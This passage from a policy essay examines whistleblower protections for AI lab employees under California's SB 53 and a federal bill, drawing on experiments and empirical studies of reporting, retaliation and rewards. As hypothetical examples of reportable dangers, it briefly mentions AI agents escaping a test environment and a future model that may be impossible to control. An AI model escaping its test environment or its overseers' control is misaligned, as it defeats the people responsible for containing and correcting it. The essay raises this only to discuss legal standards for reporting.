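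Leaks are a more serious concern. Each additional person who receives a report is someone a foreign intelligence service could target, and a government office may protect secrets less well than a lab does. This is a reason to prefer routes that end with directors, who are already entitled to the information. SB 53 keeps employees' reports out of public records and requires state officials to consider trade secrets and security before sharing them. These precautions depend on the officials' competence. An employee with no trusted route inside the company may go to a reporter instead.

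Some people will misuse whistleblower protection. An employee who expects to be dismissed can file a complaint first and call the dismissal retaliation, and an ambitious deputy can use a complaint to get rid of a rival. In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) tested the first possibility in a laboratory experiment where people played employees, employers and prosecutors. Protecting whistleblowers who only claimed to believe their accusations produced more true reports and more false ones. The false reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened the deterrent to misconduct. Requiring some factual support reduced the problem.

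The experiment supports California's decision in SB 53 to require reasonable cause before an employee can sue, even though this leaves some honest people unprotected. It also suggests that a board should investigate reports before acting on them, which OpenAI's directors largely failed to do with Sutskever's memo in 2023. SB 53 allows a company to discipline a protected employee for unrelated misconduct.

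Critics of a broad danger standard can fairly ask how a company is supposed to know what a "substantial and specific" danger is. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the answer depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The case concerned Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, whom the government dismissed in 2004 after she told a newspaper that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. She got her job back in 2011.

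That test would work reasonably well for some warnings from lab staff. "Our agents got out of the test environment last week, and we are restarting the test on Monday" describes a likely harm in the near future. "Our 2028 model may be impossible to control" describes an enormous harm, but experts disagree about its timing and likelihood, so an employee who relied on the test for protection would be taking a risk. A company could reduce that uncertainty by protecting any good-faith safety report that stays within the company, even if a court would not, since a mistaken report to a director does little damage.

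### Whether protection and rewards change reporting

The best evidence that lower risks increase reporting comes from unemployment insurance. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos compared workplaces as American states changed their unemployment benefits. When higher benefits made losing a job less costly, employees made more complaints to the federal workplace safety regulator. This supports the idea that fear keeps many people quiet, although a few hundred dollars a week would matter much less to an AI researcher with millions in unvested shares.

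Rewards seem to work too. Dyck and colleagues' health-care results suggested this, as did *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), in which Aiyesha Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos compared parts of the country where court rulings had made False Claims Act rewards easier or harder to win. Stronger incentives brought more lawsuits, and a larger share of them ended in settlements, which suggests the additional cases were not mostly frivolous. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers a reward.

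Legal protection alone has a weaker record. Dyck and colleagues saw no effect from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's job protections, and the act's early results may help explain why. Richard Moberly found in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) that during its first three years, only 3.6% of employees who complained to the Labor Department under the act won at the first stage. Some of the others probably had weak cases, and later changes to the law have helped employees. But Grassley's bill would also send AI staff to the Labor Department first, and those early results would not reassure a researcher who looked them up.

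Double back pay would also cover only part of what many lab employees stand to lose. Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 a year, loses $2.5 million in unvested shares when she is dismissed, and finds another job after six months. She has lost $200,000 in salary, so she would receive $400,000, or 16% of the value of the shares. Reinstatement might restore the shares, but she would have to return to the company that dismissed her. A court might also award their value as damages, which would change the calculation more than anything else in the bill.

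None of these studies measured what reached a board or looked separately at complaints about a chief executive. California's law may eventually make such a study possible, because every large developer it covers must now keep its directors informed of reports and how it responds to them. Researchers would need several labs to release the number of reports each quarter and how many concerned a senior leader, but no company has to publish those figures.
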